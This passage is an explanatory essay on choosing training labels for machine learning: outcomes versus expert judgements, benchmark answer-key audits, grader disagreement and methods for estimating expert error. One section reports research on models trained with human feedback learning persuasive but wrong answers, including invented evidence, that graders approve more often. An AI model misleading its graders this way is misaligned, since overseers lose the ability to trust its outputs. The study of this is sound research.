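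The diversity of the training patients also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse groups. Expert labels also helped to train the main network, although its main target was an outcome, pain. It learned to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other features of the X-ray as well, because the researchers wanted to guide it towards medically meaningful features.

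Later work on knees shows how different the two targets can be. *AI-based knee osteoarthritis progression prediction*, a review of 1,087 publications, reports that AI systems matched the expert grade 85% to 92% of the time, but had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.79 for predicting whether the disease would progress. Agreement rates and AUCs aren't directly comparable, but an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, so a system can match expert grades very well and still be only moderately good at predicting progression.

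### Whom should doctors test for a heart attack?

Emergency doctors have to decide which patients to test for a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied these decisions using 246,265 visits to a leading American hospital. They trained a model to predict which of the tested patients would go on to have bypass surgery or a stent, a tube that holds an artery open. The model used 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, such as past diagnoses and the patient's main symptom.

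Doctors tested many patients who were very unlikely to benefit. Among patients who were not in the model's training data, the share of tests that led to treatment ranged from 1% in the lowest-risk tenth to 55% in the highest. Tests on the lowest-risk fifth cost about $1.35 million per year of life saved. A common limit for good value is $150,000 per year of life saved, and 62% of all tests exceeded it. Yet doctors tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group.

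A model trained on the doctors' decisions would have learned the same pattern. The formula that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. Doctors weighted the variables they used fairly well, though they gave too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain, and they ignored many weaker variables that were useful in combination.

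The low value of many tests is fairly clear, because the hospital knew what those tests had led to. It is harder to judge whether doctors should have tested the patients they didn't test. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients in this group would have found 2,738 positive cases, about ten times as many as doctors found in the same set of visits. Mullainathan and Obermeyer thought this implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs). Adding ECG data lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had ECGs.

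They therefore checked whether patients died or had serious heart trouble in the next 30 days, which they could observe without a test. In the two highest-risk groups of untested patients, 8.3% did. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test when the risk reaches 2%. Even among high-risk patients who had not had an ECG, the rate was 4.3%.

Chance differences in testing rates between shifts provided more direct evidence. Patients did not choose their shift. High-risk patients who arrived on the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year, a reduction of roughly a third, while patients as a whole gained no detectable benefit. This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, but it makes it much harder to argue that the doctors were right about whom to test.

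### When outcomes are missing for some cases

The missing test results are an example of the *selective labels problem*, in which a human decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome. A manager who never sees rejected applicants at work has the same problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses bail decisions as an example. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody can know whether the defendant would have come back to court.

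Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, but 50 of them have relatives in the courtroom. The judge releases only those 50, and five of them (10%) fail to return. Twenty of the other 50 (40%) would have failed to return if the judge had released them. The relatives aren't recorded in the files, so a model trained on these outcomes will predict a 10% risk for defendants with such files, when the true figure for all 100 is 25%.

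Labelling every jailed defendant as having caused no trouble would be even worse, because the model would learn that the people judges feared most were the safest. The model's errors can also run opposite to the judge's prejudice. If a judge releases only the safest members of one group, those released will behave unusually well, and the model may underestimate the risk posed by the rest of the group.

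Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this by using differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases more or less at random, and out of 100 defendants each, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge 80. The researchers can use a model to choose ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. That leaves 80 released defendants, the same number as the strict judge, and the researchers know what all 80 did. If ten of them failed to return to court, compared with 14 of the strict judge's 80, the model chose better than the strict judge.

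This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved, but it can't test a model that would release someone whom even the lenient judge jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues' broader simulation had to estimate that behavior. It suggested that a model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less reliable than the comparison between judges, but the potential gain is large enough to remain even if the estimates are off by a good deal.

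Researchers can also extrapolate from the differences between judges. If the failure rate among released defendants rises steadily from the strictest judges to the most lenient, researchers can extend the trend to estimate the rate for an imaginary judge who releases everyone. The estimate is more convincing if some real judges release nearly everyone.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a different remedy, which is to fill some of the gaps by treating experts' choices as labels where they consistently make the same choice. This is sensible if the experts agree because the right answer is clear, but it also puts any mistake they all share back into the labels.

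### When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in

Developers can have an outcome for every case and still train on the wrong outcome. Many American health systems use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined a widely used algorithm that predicted the cost of a patient's care. At the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. The researchers estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who received extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

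The algorithm went wrong because unequal access to care means less money goes to Black patients than to equally ill white patients. If two patients both need $10,000 of care, but one can get only $6,000, an algorithm that accurately predicts cost will rank that patient as less needy. Checking the predictions against actual costs would not reveal the problem. The researchers found it by comparing the scores with signs of uncontrolled illness.

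Cost was an appealing label partly because no doctor had to assign it. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer calls it an efficient summary of a person's health care needs and points out that many datasets already include it. But leaving out expert opinion didn't make the label neutral, because the spending figures still reflected who had been able to see a doctor.

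"Heart attack" has no single obvious label. Obermeyer (2023), in *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, asks whether a model should predict troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, or a particular pattern on an ECG. Neither is the same as a blocked artery. Even the outcome used in the heart study, a stent or surgery, depends on a cardiologist's decision.

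This flaw doesn't undermine the study's main findings. If cardiologists treat too readily, more tests look successful, so the study underestimates the number of wasted tests. And the evidence on untested patients came from deaths and heart trouble, not stents. An imperfect outcome can be good enough if researchers know which way it is likely to be biased.

### When treatment changes the outcome

Good care can also make dangerous cases look safe. Suppose a hospital sends all pneumonia patients who have asthma straight to intensive care. With ordinary care, 20 in 100 of them would die, but with intensive care only 5 do. Among other pneumonia patients, who get ordinary care, 10 in 100 die. A model trained on these outcomes will predict that patients with asthma are half as likely to die as the others.

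That prediction is correct under the hospital's current practice. But using it to decide who needs intensive care would be dangerous, because the patients ranked as safest would lose the treatment that was keeping them alive. A doctor labelling the same patients by urgency would probably do better, because the doctor knows why so few of them died.

The model can create the same problem once people act on its warnings. If it correctly warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and a nurse prevents the deterioration, the record will show a patient who stayed well. Retraining the model on such records will teach it that the warning was a false alarm.

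To avoid this, researchers have to separate a patient's risk from the effect of treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did this by checking for later heart trouble only in untested patients, who had not received a stent, and by comparing shifts. In other settings, researchers may need a randomised trial, or at least a record of who received which treatment and why.

### Learning to forecast from what happened

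Forecasts of public events avoid many of these problems. Everyone can see who won an election, and a single forecast seldom affects the result. Developers can therefore train a language model without any expert forecasts, by giving it questions whose answers are now known and rewarding it for assigning high probabilities to what happened.

A single outcome, however, contains very little information about probability. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time, and an expert always forecasts 60%. The expert is off by ten percentage points, while a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1, is off by 30 or 70 percentage points. The average of 21 outcomes is typically off by about ten points (√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 21) = 0.1), which makes it about as accurate as the expert. With 2,100 outcomes the typical error falls to one point, but the expert's forecast is still ten points too low. Expert labels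 are therefore more useful than outcomes when data are scarce, but not when data are plentiful.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi et al., 2024) describes an early system that was less accurate than human forecasters. Its mean squared error was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the combined forecasts of a human crowd and 0.25 for always answering 50%. As part of their method, Halawi and colleagues trained the model on its own reasoning from cases where it had beaten the crowd.

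*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger, 2025) used outcomes instead of human forecasts to train models. The models produced pairs of forecasts for the same question, and the researchers trained them to prefer whichever forecast was closer to what happened. Accuracy improved by 7% to 10% over both the original models and a comparison model trained with randomly shuffled labels. The second comparison suggests that the models learned from the outcomes, and not merely from extra practice at writing forecasts.

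*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, a follow-up the same year, trained a fairly small model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model matched or exceeded the accuracy of OpenAI's much larger o1, and simulated bets based on its forecasts returned more than 10%. This suggests that its forecasts contained information the market price did not reflect, though it is easier to profit from simulated bets than from real ones, which can move the price and may not find anyone to take the other side.

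All such results depend on the model not having seen the answers. A model's training data may include reports of the event, and a search for old news can return a page that someone updated afterwards. The choice of questions can also reveal answers. If a test in 2025 includes only questions that have already been settled, the answer to "Will this minister resign before 2030?" must be yes. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by giving their model a fixed archive of news instead of a live search, and by testing it on events from later months. The safest test is to record forecasts before anyone knows the answers, but researchers have to wait for the results.

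### Choosing the label

Outcomes are better labels than expert opinions for a task like forecasting tomorrow's rain, because the result is known quickly, instruments record it whatever the forecaster said, and it is exactly what people want to know. Outcomes are also worth some effort to collect when there is reason to think that experts share a mistake, as there was with the unexplained gap in knee pain.

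Expert labels are better when an expert can see the answer more or less directly. A radiologist can tell whether a chest X-ray shows a breathing tube, and using how the patient later fares as the label would only add noise. Expert labels are also useful when the outcome is rare or comes very late. Few bridges collapse, so a model trained only on collapses would have very few examples, whereas engineers can point out weaknesses in thousands of designs.

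Many tasks contain both kinds of question. Survival records can help answer whether a new drug will prolong a patient's life, but whether an extra month is worth severe side effects depends on what the patient values.

Some ethical and aesthetic judgements can't be checked against any later event. A novel's sales figures don't measure how good it is. Following up white lies might show how often they spared someone's feelings, but people who agreed on those facts could still disagree about whether the lies were wrong. Researchers can measure how consistently a panel of critics or ethicists judges such cases and how much its members agree, but they have no independent standard for measuring the panel's accuracy. A model trained on the panel's labels can learn to predict its verdicts, but the developers have to defend their choice of panel by argument.

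## How reliable are experts when they grade or write answers for language models?

Experts should be more reliable the more easily their judgements can be checked against facts. They should therefore be especially reliable in mathematics and programming, where anyone with the skill can rework a calculation or run a program. Yet audits in 2026 found that, in both fields, many of the tests used to compare the strongest AI models had faulty questions or answer keys.

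### Mathematics

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems written and checked by professional mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these are 42% of the whole benchmark, the figure mentioned earlier. The share corrected or removed was similar for the hardest problems (19 of 50) and the rest (128 of 300).

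Epoch AI had expected far fewer errors. Mathematicians had reviewed every problem before release, and second reviews of a random subsample, arranged by Epoch AI, found errors in about one problem in 20. In a later analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that checking a solution is a different task from finding one. A reviewer who finds the author's argument convincing may not repeat a calculation that took the author two days. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as "small but critical", which fits this explanation. If the author drops a factor of two halfway through a long derivation, the argument still looks sound but the final number is wrong.

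This is consistent with the theory, because mathematicians get unusually poor feedback on the answer keys they write. Colleagues who use a published theorem may notice that it is wrong, but almost nobody uses the answer to a secret test problem. Skill built over years of proving theorems can carry over to writing keys only if someone else solves the problems independently and tells the mathematician the results.

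Underestimating the error rate also distorted conclusions about what AI could do. When Epoch assumed a 10% error rate, models had together solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch concluded that models probably couldn't solve about 20% of them. Some of those problems may have had wrong answers in the key. On the corrected version, every model's score rose and the ranking stayed similar, as we would expect if most of the errors were unrelated to the mistakes models make.

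### Programming

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model is given the code and a description of the bug, and hidden tests check whether its fix works. To create this version of SWE-bench in 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks, then kept 500.

Those reviews missed a good deal. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%):

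- In 49 tasks, the tests insisted on details that a correct fix did not need. One imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered things the description had not asked for. In one of these, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the description covers only one.
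- The other seven had various problems.

The 59.4% applies to the tasks that were hardest for o3. If the remaining 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated this rate at roughly 5% to 10%.

Faulty tasks are much more common among the tasks that models fail than in the full set. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, and a model gets 90% of the other 950 right. It will fail 95 of the sound questions and nearly all of the faulty ones, so about a third of its failures (50 of 145) will come from errors in the key. As models improve, they fail fewer sound questions, so the faulty share of their failures grows. Developers also raise the share of faulty questions when they make a benchmark harder by keeping only the questions that current models get wrong.

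OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its engineers thought almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which mentioned an option that the tests required but the task description omitted. Passing a faulty test can therefore show that a model has seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).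 Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the true figure could be higher.

A model can still pass a "broken" task. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, or about 587, but the engineers counted only 482 as sound, so these models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in 4.1%. A score on SWE-bench Pro could therefore be too low or too high.

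### Why these errors could be found

Without relying on whoever wrote the answer key or the tests, an auditor can solve a doubtful mathematics problem again, and an engineer can write a correct fix and see whether the tests reject it. Several independent attempts can also expose an error that nobody suspected. If four people working separately all get 1,872 and the key gives 936, the key is worth rechecking, because people who make different mistakes rarely reach the same wrong number.

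AI models have made such attempts much easier. A month before the correction, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that people would check them. OpenAI also thinks flaws are easier to detect than they were even recently, because models can inspect tests and failed attempts in much greater depth.

An audit that starts from models' failures will find errors in the answer key that lower the models' scores, but it will miss a wrong answer that the models also give. When models help to correct the key, their shared mistakes can end up in it, so people still need to confirm each change.

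### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities, so auditing it can show how well auditors settle disputes in different fields. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside specialists review each question, answer and worked solution, and had several AI models attempt each question eight times. Their own experts then made the decisions.

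| Outcome of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sound as released | 668 | 27% |
| Revised and then approved | 1,143 | 46% |
| Uncertain | 689 | 28% |

The 73% may include many questions whose answers were correct, because the reviewers approved a question without changes only if they saw no serious ambiguity, and a revision could simply correct the notation or add a missing assumption. The change in scores better shows how much the errors mattered. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. If nearly all of the overall gain came from those questions, they made up between about a sixth and a third of the exam.

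That range is fairly close to an earlier estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse, which reported in 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, so a further check by people who don't develop models would be useful.

The 689 uncertain questions are the most relevant to the theory. The reviewers attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought others could reproduce a correction. They put questions from fields with weaker standards of proof in the uncertain group, along with any that depended on unstated assumptions or on which experts still disagreed. The reviewers chose the five fields in advance, so the pattern shows that they expected to be unable to settle disputes in other fields. It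 is not independent evidence that experts in those other fields are less accurate.

### Grading professional work

Most professional work has no answer key, so developers ask experts which of two pieces is better or whether an answer meets a standard. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) is a set of tasks, such as writing a legal brief, from 44 occupations. People who work in each occupation compare a model's attempt with one by a human professional, without being told which is which. Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

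The earlier arithmetic for two judges with independent errors helps interpret the 71% agreement rate. If there are no ties and one piece is always truly better, graders who are each right 82% of the time will agree on 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 70% of pairs, so these graders could be quite good judges. But the agreement rate can't show whether they disagree because they make errors or because they have different ideas of what makes a good brief, in which case "right 82% of the time" would mean little.

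HealthBench, which OpenAI also released in 2025, breaks the judgement into smaller parts. Physicians wrote criteria for judging a chatbot's replies in 5,000 health conversations, such as whether a reply advises the user to seek emergency care. When physicians judged whether replies met some of the most widely applicable criteria, they agreed about 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the type of criterion. The lower end of that range is poor, since two people who answer yes or no by tossing coins agree half the time. Narrow questions evidently don't guarantee agreement if they still need clinical judgement.

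HealthBench also asked physicians to write ideal replies. Physicians who could see replies from September 2024 models improved on them, but those who saw replies from April 2025 models did not. This is weak evidence that the models knew more medicine than the physicians, because a long reply that covers many points will meet more criteria, and busy doctors don't usually write that way. But it does suggest that a doctor's answer is no longer automatically a better training example than the model's own.

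### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Mental health support has almost every feature that the theory associates with poor judgement. The outcome depends on human behaviour and takes months to appear, and the person who made the judgement may never learn of it. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested how closely experts agree when they judge this kind of support.

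The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and addiction, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages. Three certified psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together discussing the rating scales and practising on other examples. They then rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model had written each reply.

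The table gives intraclass correlations, in the version that counts a constant gap between raters as disagreement.

| Factor | One psychiatrist | Average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
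| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.40 as poor. Even correctness, which seems the most factual of the factors, scores only 0.204.

#### Suicide and self-harm

Jafari and colleagues report that the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies concerning suicide and self-harm, which made up seven of the ten replies with the widest disagreement. They measured disagreement as the average distance of a reply's three ratings from their mean. This averaged 0.598 of a point for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, slightly below the 0.602 for hallucinations but above the 0.461 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which was the lowest.

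The gap between suicide and ADHD was 0.137 points, with a confidence interval from 0.024 to 0.256. That is small on a five-point scale, and it looks larger than it should because the two categories are at opposite ends of a list of ten. The direction of the gap fits the theory. Clinicians predict suicide only slightly better than chance, according to a review that Jafari and colleagues cite, so psychiatrists have had little opportunity to learn which words help.

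#### What the psychiatrists said

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and gave the highest average rating (4.19). Expert B (3.76) cared most about whether a reply would lead the user to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could drive someone away. Expert C (3.64) stressed that a reply suited to one culture might be wrong in another.

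The experts differed most on boundaries. Expert C said a reply earned a high grade only if it told users that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. As a result, C gave 332 of the 360 replies a score of 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are coherent clinical philosophies, and that neither averaging scores nor adding raters can resolve the disagreement. For example, averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, a score that neither rater believes is right.

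#### Can aggregation resolve it?

More raters would certainly make the average more stable. If *r* is the figure for one rater, the figure for the average of *n* similar raters is:

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For active listening, this gives 0.56 with three psychiatrists, which matches the study's result, and 0.81 with ten. For boundaries, it would take about 30 psychiatrists to reach 0.74. A developer can therefore find out what psychiatrists think on average by asking enough of them. But a large panel can't show whether users need to be told that they are talking to an AI, and Jafari and colleagues are right that averaging the ratings on that question hides a choice.

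The evidence doesn't fully support their stronger claim that the disagreement comes from philosophy rather than measurement error. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody knows how consistent their individual ratings were. If they were no more consistent than the clinical psychologists in Shanteau's table, much of the disagreement would be random. Each outlook was also represented by only one person, so we can't tell whether a difference reflects a school of thought or a personal habit. People who explain their judgements afterwards can also make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was.

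Some of the statistics are also weaker evidence of a clash between raters than they appear. When A gave a reply 4 for boundaries, C gave it 2 in 96% of cases. But C also gave 2 to 89% of the other replies, so C's score depended little on A's. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that some raters scored replies high where others scored them low. But a constant gap between raters is enough to make alpha negative. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, alpha is close to −1, even though neither has scored any reply above another. Constant gaps matter less when developers ask raters which of two replies is better, as they often do for reward models, because a strict rater and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply.

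The scoring guide may have caused part of the gap. It defines a 2 for boundaries as a reply that has no disclaimer *and* oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. A reply with no disclaimer that doesn't overstep fits none of the five descriptions well, so the psychiatrists had to decide for themselves which half of the definition mattered. The retina specialists who had used different distances from the centre of the eye solved a similar problem by agreeing on a rule.

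In the printed guide to the harm scales, a 5 means no foreseeable harm. C gave the highest scores for both severity and likelihood of harm, and Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that C thought the replies the most dangerous. If C followed the guide, however, C thought the replies safer than the other two did, and so was not a consistently severe critic.

Finally, the psychiatrists saw only one message and one reply, with no history or information about the user. Expert B said that raters had to imagine the person, and added, "I might imagine a different person than you do." This disagreement comes from missing facts, so more information about the user might reduce it. Longer conversations would provide some of that information, but they would also give raters more to disagree about.

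Jafari and colleagues call the result an existence proof that needs repeating with other panels. It is good evidence that a few psychiatrists' scores for single replies are a poor basis for training a model. We don't yet know how much of the disagreement would remain with clearer definitions, repeated ratings and fuller cases.

### Judging research

Scientists constantly judge each other's work, but they often wait years to learn whether a paper mattered, and they seldom learn what became of papers they rejected. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, has twice measured how consistent its peer review is by sending the same submissions to two separate committees.

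In 2014, the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on 35% (2 × 0.23 × 0.77), so kappa is only about 0.26. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted. When the organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23%, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.34.

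Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, later compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers cited the papers. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports no correlation for accepted papers, but some for rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, since fashionable papers can be cited often. Still, a model trained on these reviewers' scores would probably become better at spotting serious faults than at recognising important work.

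This matters for experiments in which experts judge research by AI systems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended similarly.

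The original authors should be better judges than an ordinary reviewer, because they have spent months on the question and know where the difficulties are. But they also have their own answer and may undervalue a different approach. The conference rejects 77% of submissions, so if the original authors had been equally strict, they would have rejected two typical human papers 0.77² = 59% of the time. Two rejections are therefore a reason to doubt that the agents can do research unaided, but only weak evidence of how the agents compare with the average researcher who submits to NeurIPS.

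### Training towards the grader's approval

Graders can reward only what they notice. A model trained on their ratings learns whatever raises those ratings, including how to make mistakes harder to see.

Suppose a model gets 40% of difficult questions right, and graders approve every correct answer and catch 90% of the wrong ones. The model then learns to support its answers with confident explanations and plausible references, and graders now catch only 50% of the wrong ones.

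| | Plain answers | Persuasive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 40% |
| Wrong but approved | 6% | 30% |
| Total approved | 46% | 70% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 13% | 43% |

The graders' approval rate rises by 24 percentage points, even though the model's answers are no more accurate. Training would favour the persuasive style even if it made the model worse. If only 30% of its answers were correct, graders would still approve 65%. This could happen without anyone intending it, and anyone looking only at the ratings would think the model had improved.

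In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. After training, the models convinced people more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Some answers relied on invented evidence, and some faulty programs were harder to read or passed the simple tests that people tried.

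Other researchers later reviewed the study's code and reported serious bugs that had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. The arithmetic above still holds, because it depends only on graders missing more errors in some styles of answer than in others. But there is now much less evidence that ordinary training on human ratings has an effect as large as the one Wen and colleagues measured.

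## How can expert labels be made more dependable?

A developer who doubts a set of expert labels can look for better experts, change the task, or combine the experts' answers differently. Each remedy fixes only some faults, so it helps to find out what is wrong first. That is hard when nobody has the correct answers, but some tests need none and others need only a few.

### Showing experts the same case twice

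The simplest test is to mix repeated cases into the work. A radiologist who labels 1,000 scans might see 50 of them twice, some weeks apart. The ratio that *Empirical assessment of expertise* introduced, now known as the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, turns the results into a single score:

index = variance between different cases ÷ variance across repeats of the same case

Suppose two doctors rate how urgently patients need treatment, and each doctor's ratings have a variance of 20 between patients. When the first doctor rates the same patient repeatedly, the ratings have a variance of 2, so the index is 20 ÷ 2 = 10. The second doctor's repeated ratings have a variance of 10, so the index is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. Someone who answered at random would score about 1, because their ratings would vary as much for one patient as between patients.

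Any judge who consistently follows an irrelevant cue can score well on this index. Suppose a recruiter rates applicants for an office job entirely by height. Heights differ between applicants, but each applicant's height stays the same, so the ratings might have a variance of 20 between applicants and only 0.5 across repeats. Dividing the first by the second gives an index of 40, four times the better doctor's, even though height has nothing to do with the job.

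The index is most useful where people clearly have some skill and errors are too rare to count. In experiments on simulated air traffic control reported in *Performance Evaluation of Expert Team Members* (Weiss, 2007), researchers calculated the index from the time aircraft took to cross a controller's sector. It tracked improvement with practice better than the number of errors did. In more realistic simulations with professional controllers, higher scores went with fewer separation errors, in which aircraft come too close together. But the researchers needed to know the job well enough to choose crossing time, because an index based on how long controllers spoke on the radio might have given high scores for something irrelevant.

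The same project tested the index on tasks with known answers. For 12 experienced golfers, rankings by the index correlated at 0.68 with rankings by how close their putts came to the target. For 20 students doing mental arithmetic, the correlation was 0.46. A measure of how closely each golfer's putts matched the group's average distances did better than the index (0.89). This second measure works when the group is about right on average, as these golfers were, but it would give high scores to radiologists who all made the same mistake.

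The index failed in a study of pilots. Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins (2009), in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather scenarios. The three groups' index scores did not differ significantly. The qualified pilots distinguished best between scenarios, but the geography students were the most consistent, perhaps because they remembered their earlier ratings, which they could do without knowing how dangerous the weather was.

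The researchers then added a task designed to make earlier answers harder to remember, and scores rose with flight experience. This second study included only qualified pilots, so it doesn't show that the new procedure can distinguish pilots from geographers. Flight experience is also a poor proxy for accuracy.

Repeated cases are still worth including because they reveal random error, which developers can reduce by averaging repeated judgements. If an expert's test-retest correlation is 0.5, the average of four separate judgements has a reliability of (4 × 0.5) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 0.8. This raises the ceiling on the expert's accuracy from √0.5 = 0.71 to √0.8 = 0.89.

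### Estimating error rates without the answers

When several experts label the same cases, their pattern of agreement contains clues about who is most accurate. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a way to use these clues for patient records with no known true answer. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the correct label for each case, for example by majority vote.
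2. Use those labels to estimate each expert's error rates.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to experts with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose doctors A, B and C label 400 scans, half of which show cancer, and each doctor misses cancers as often as they raise false alarms. All three agree on 215 scans. A disagrees with the other two on 35, B on 75 and C on 75.

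By majority vote, A is wrong on 35 of the 400 scans (8.75%), and B and C on 75 each (18.75%). When A disagrees with the other two, either A is right and both of them are wrong, or the reverse:

- A is right: 0.9125 × 0.1875² = 0.032
- A is wrong: 0.0875 × 0.8125² = 0.058

A therefore has about a 36% chance of being right on each of these 35 scans. The method gives A's answer a weight of 36% and the other answer 64%, weights the answers for the remaining scans in the same way, and then calculates new error rates.

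| Round | A's error rate | B's and C's error rate | Chance that A is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8% | 18.8% | 36% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 22.1% | 44% |
| 3 | 8.7% | 23.1% | 48% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 23.4% | 51% |
| Eventually | 5.0% | 25.0% | 68% |

From the fourth round on, A's opinion outweighs B's and C's together. If the doctors' errors are independent, the final error rates are exactly those that would produce this pattern of agreement. The final labels would then be right 95% of the time, compared with 92% for the majority vote.

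Dawid and Skene's full method estimates missed cancers and false alarms separately, which can make the final labels more accurate. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated a mixture of expert and mediocre annotators, with three labelling each item. The method recovered 88.7% of the correct labels, compared with 85.4% for majority voting. When annotators' error rates depended on the true answer, the difference was larger, at 88.1% compared with 79.4%. These annotators were simulated, so the results are weak evidence about experts who learned from the same teachers and may make the same mistakes.

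#### When experts share errors

The method can go badly wrong when experts make the same mistakes. Suppose A is still wrong on 5% of scans and B and C on 25%, but B and C had the same teacher and are always wrong together. Because B and C now agree on every scan, the method estimates their error rate as zero. It counts A as wrong on the 110 scans where A disagrees with them, an error rate of 27.5%. The method's labels are right only 75% of the time, compared with 95% for A alone.

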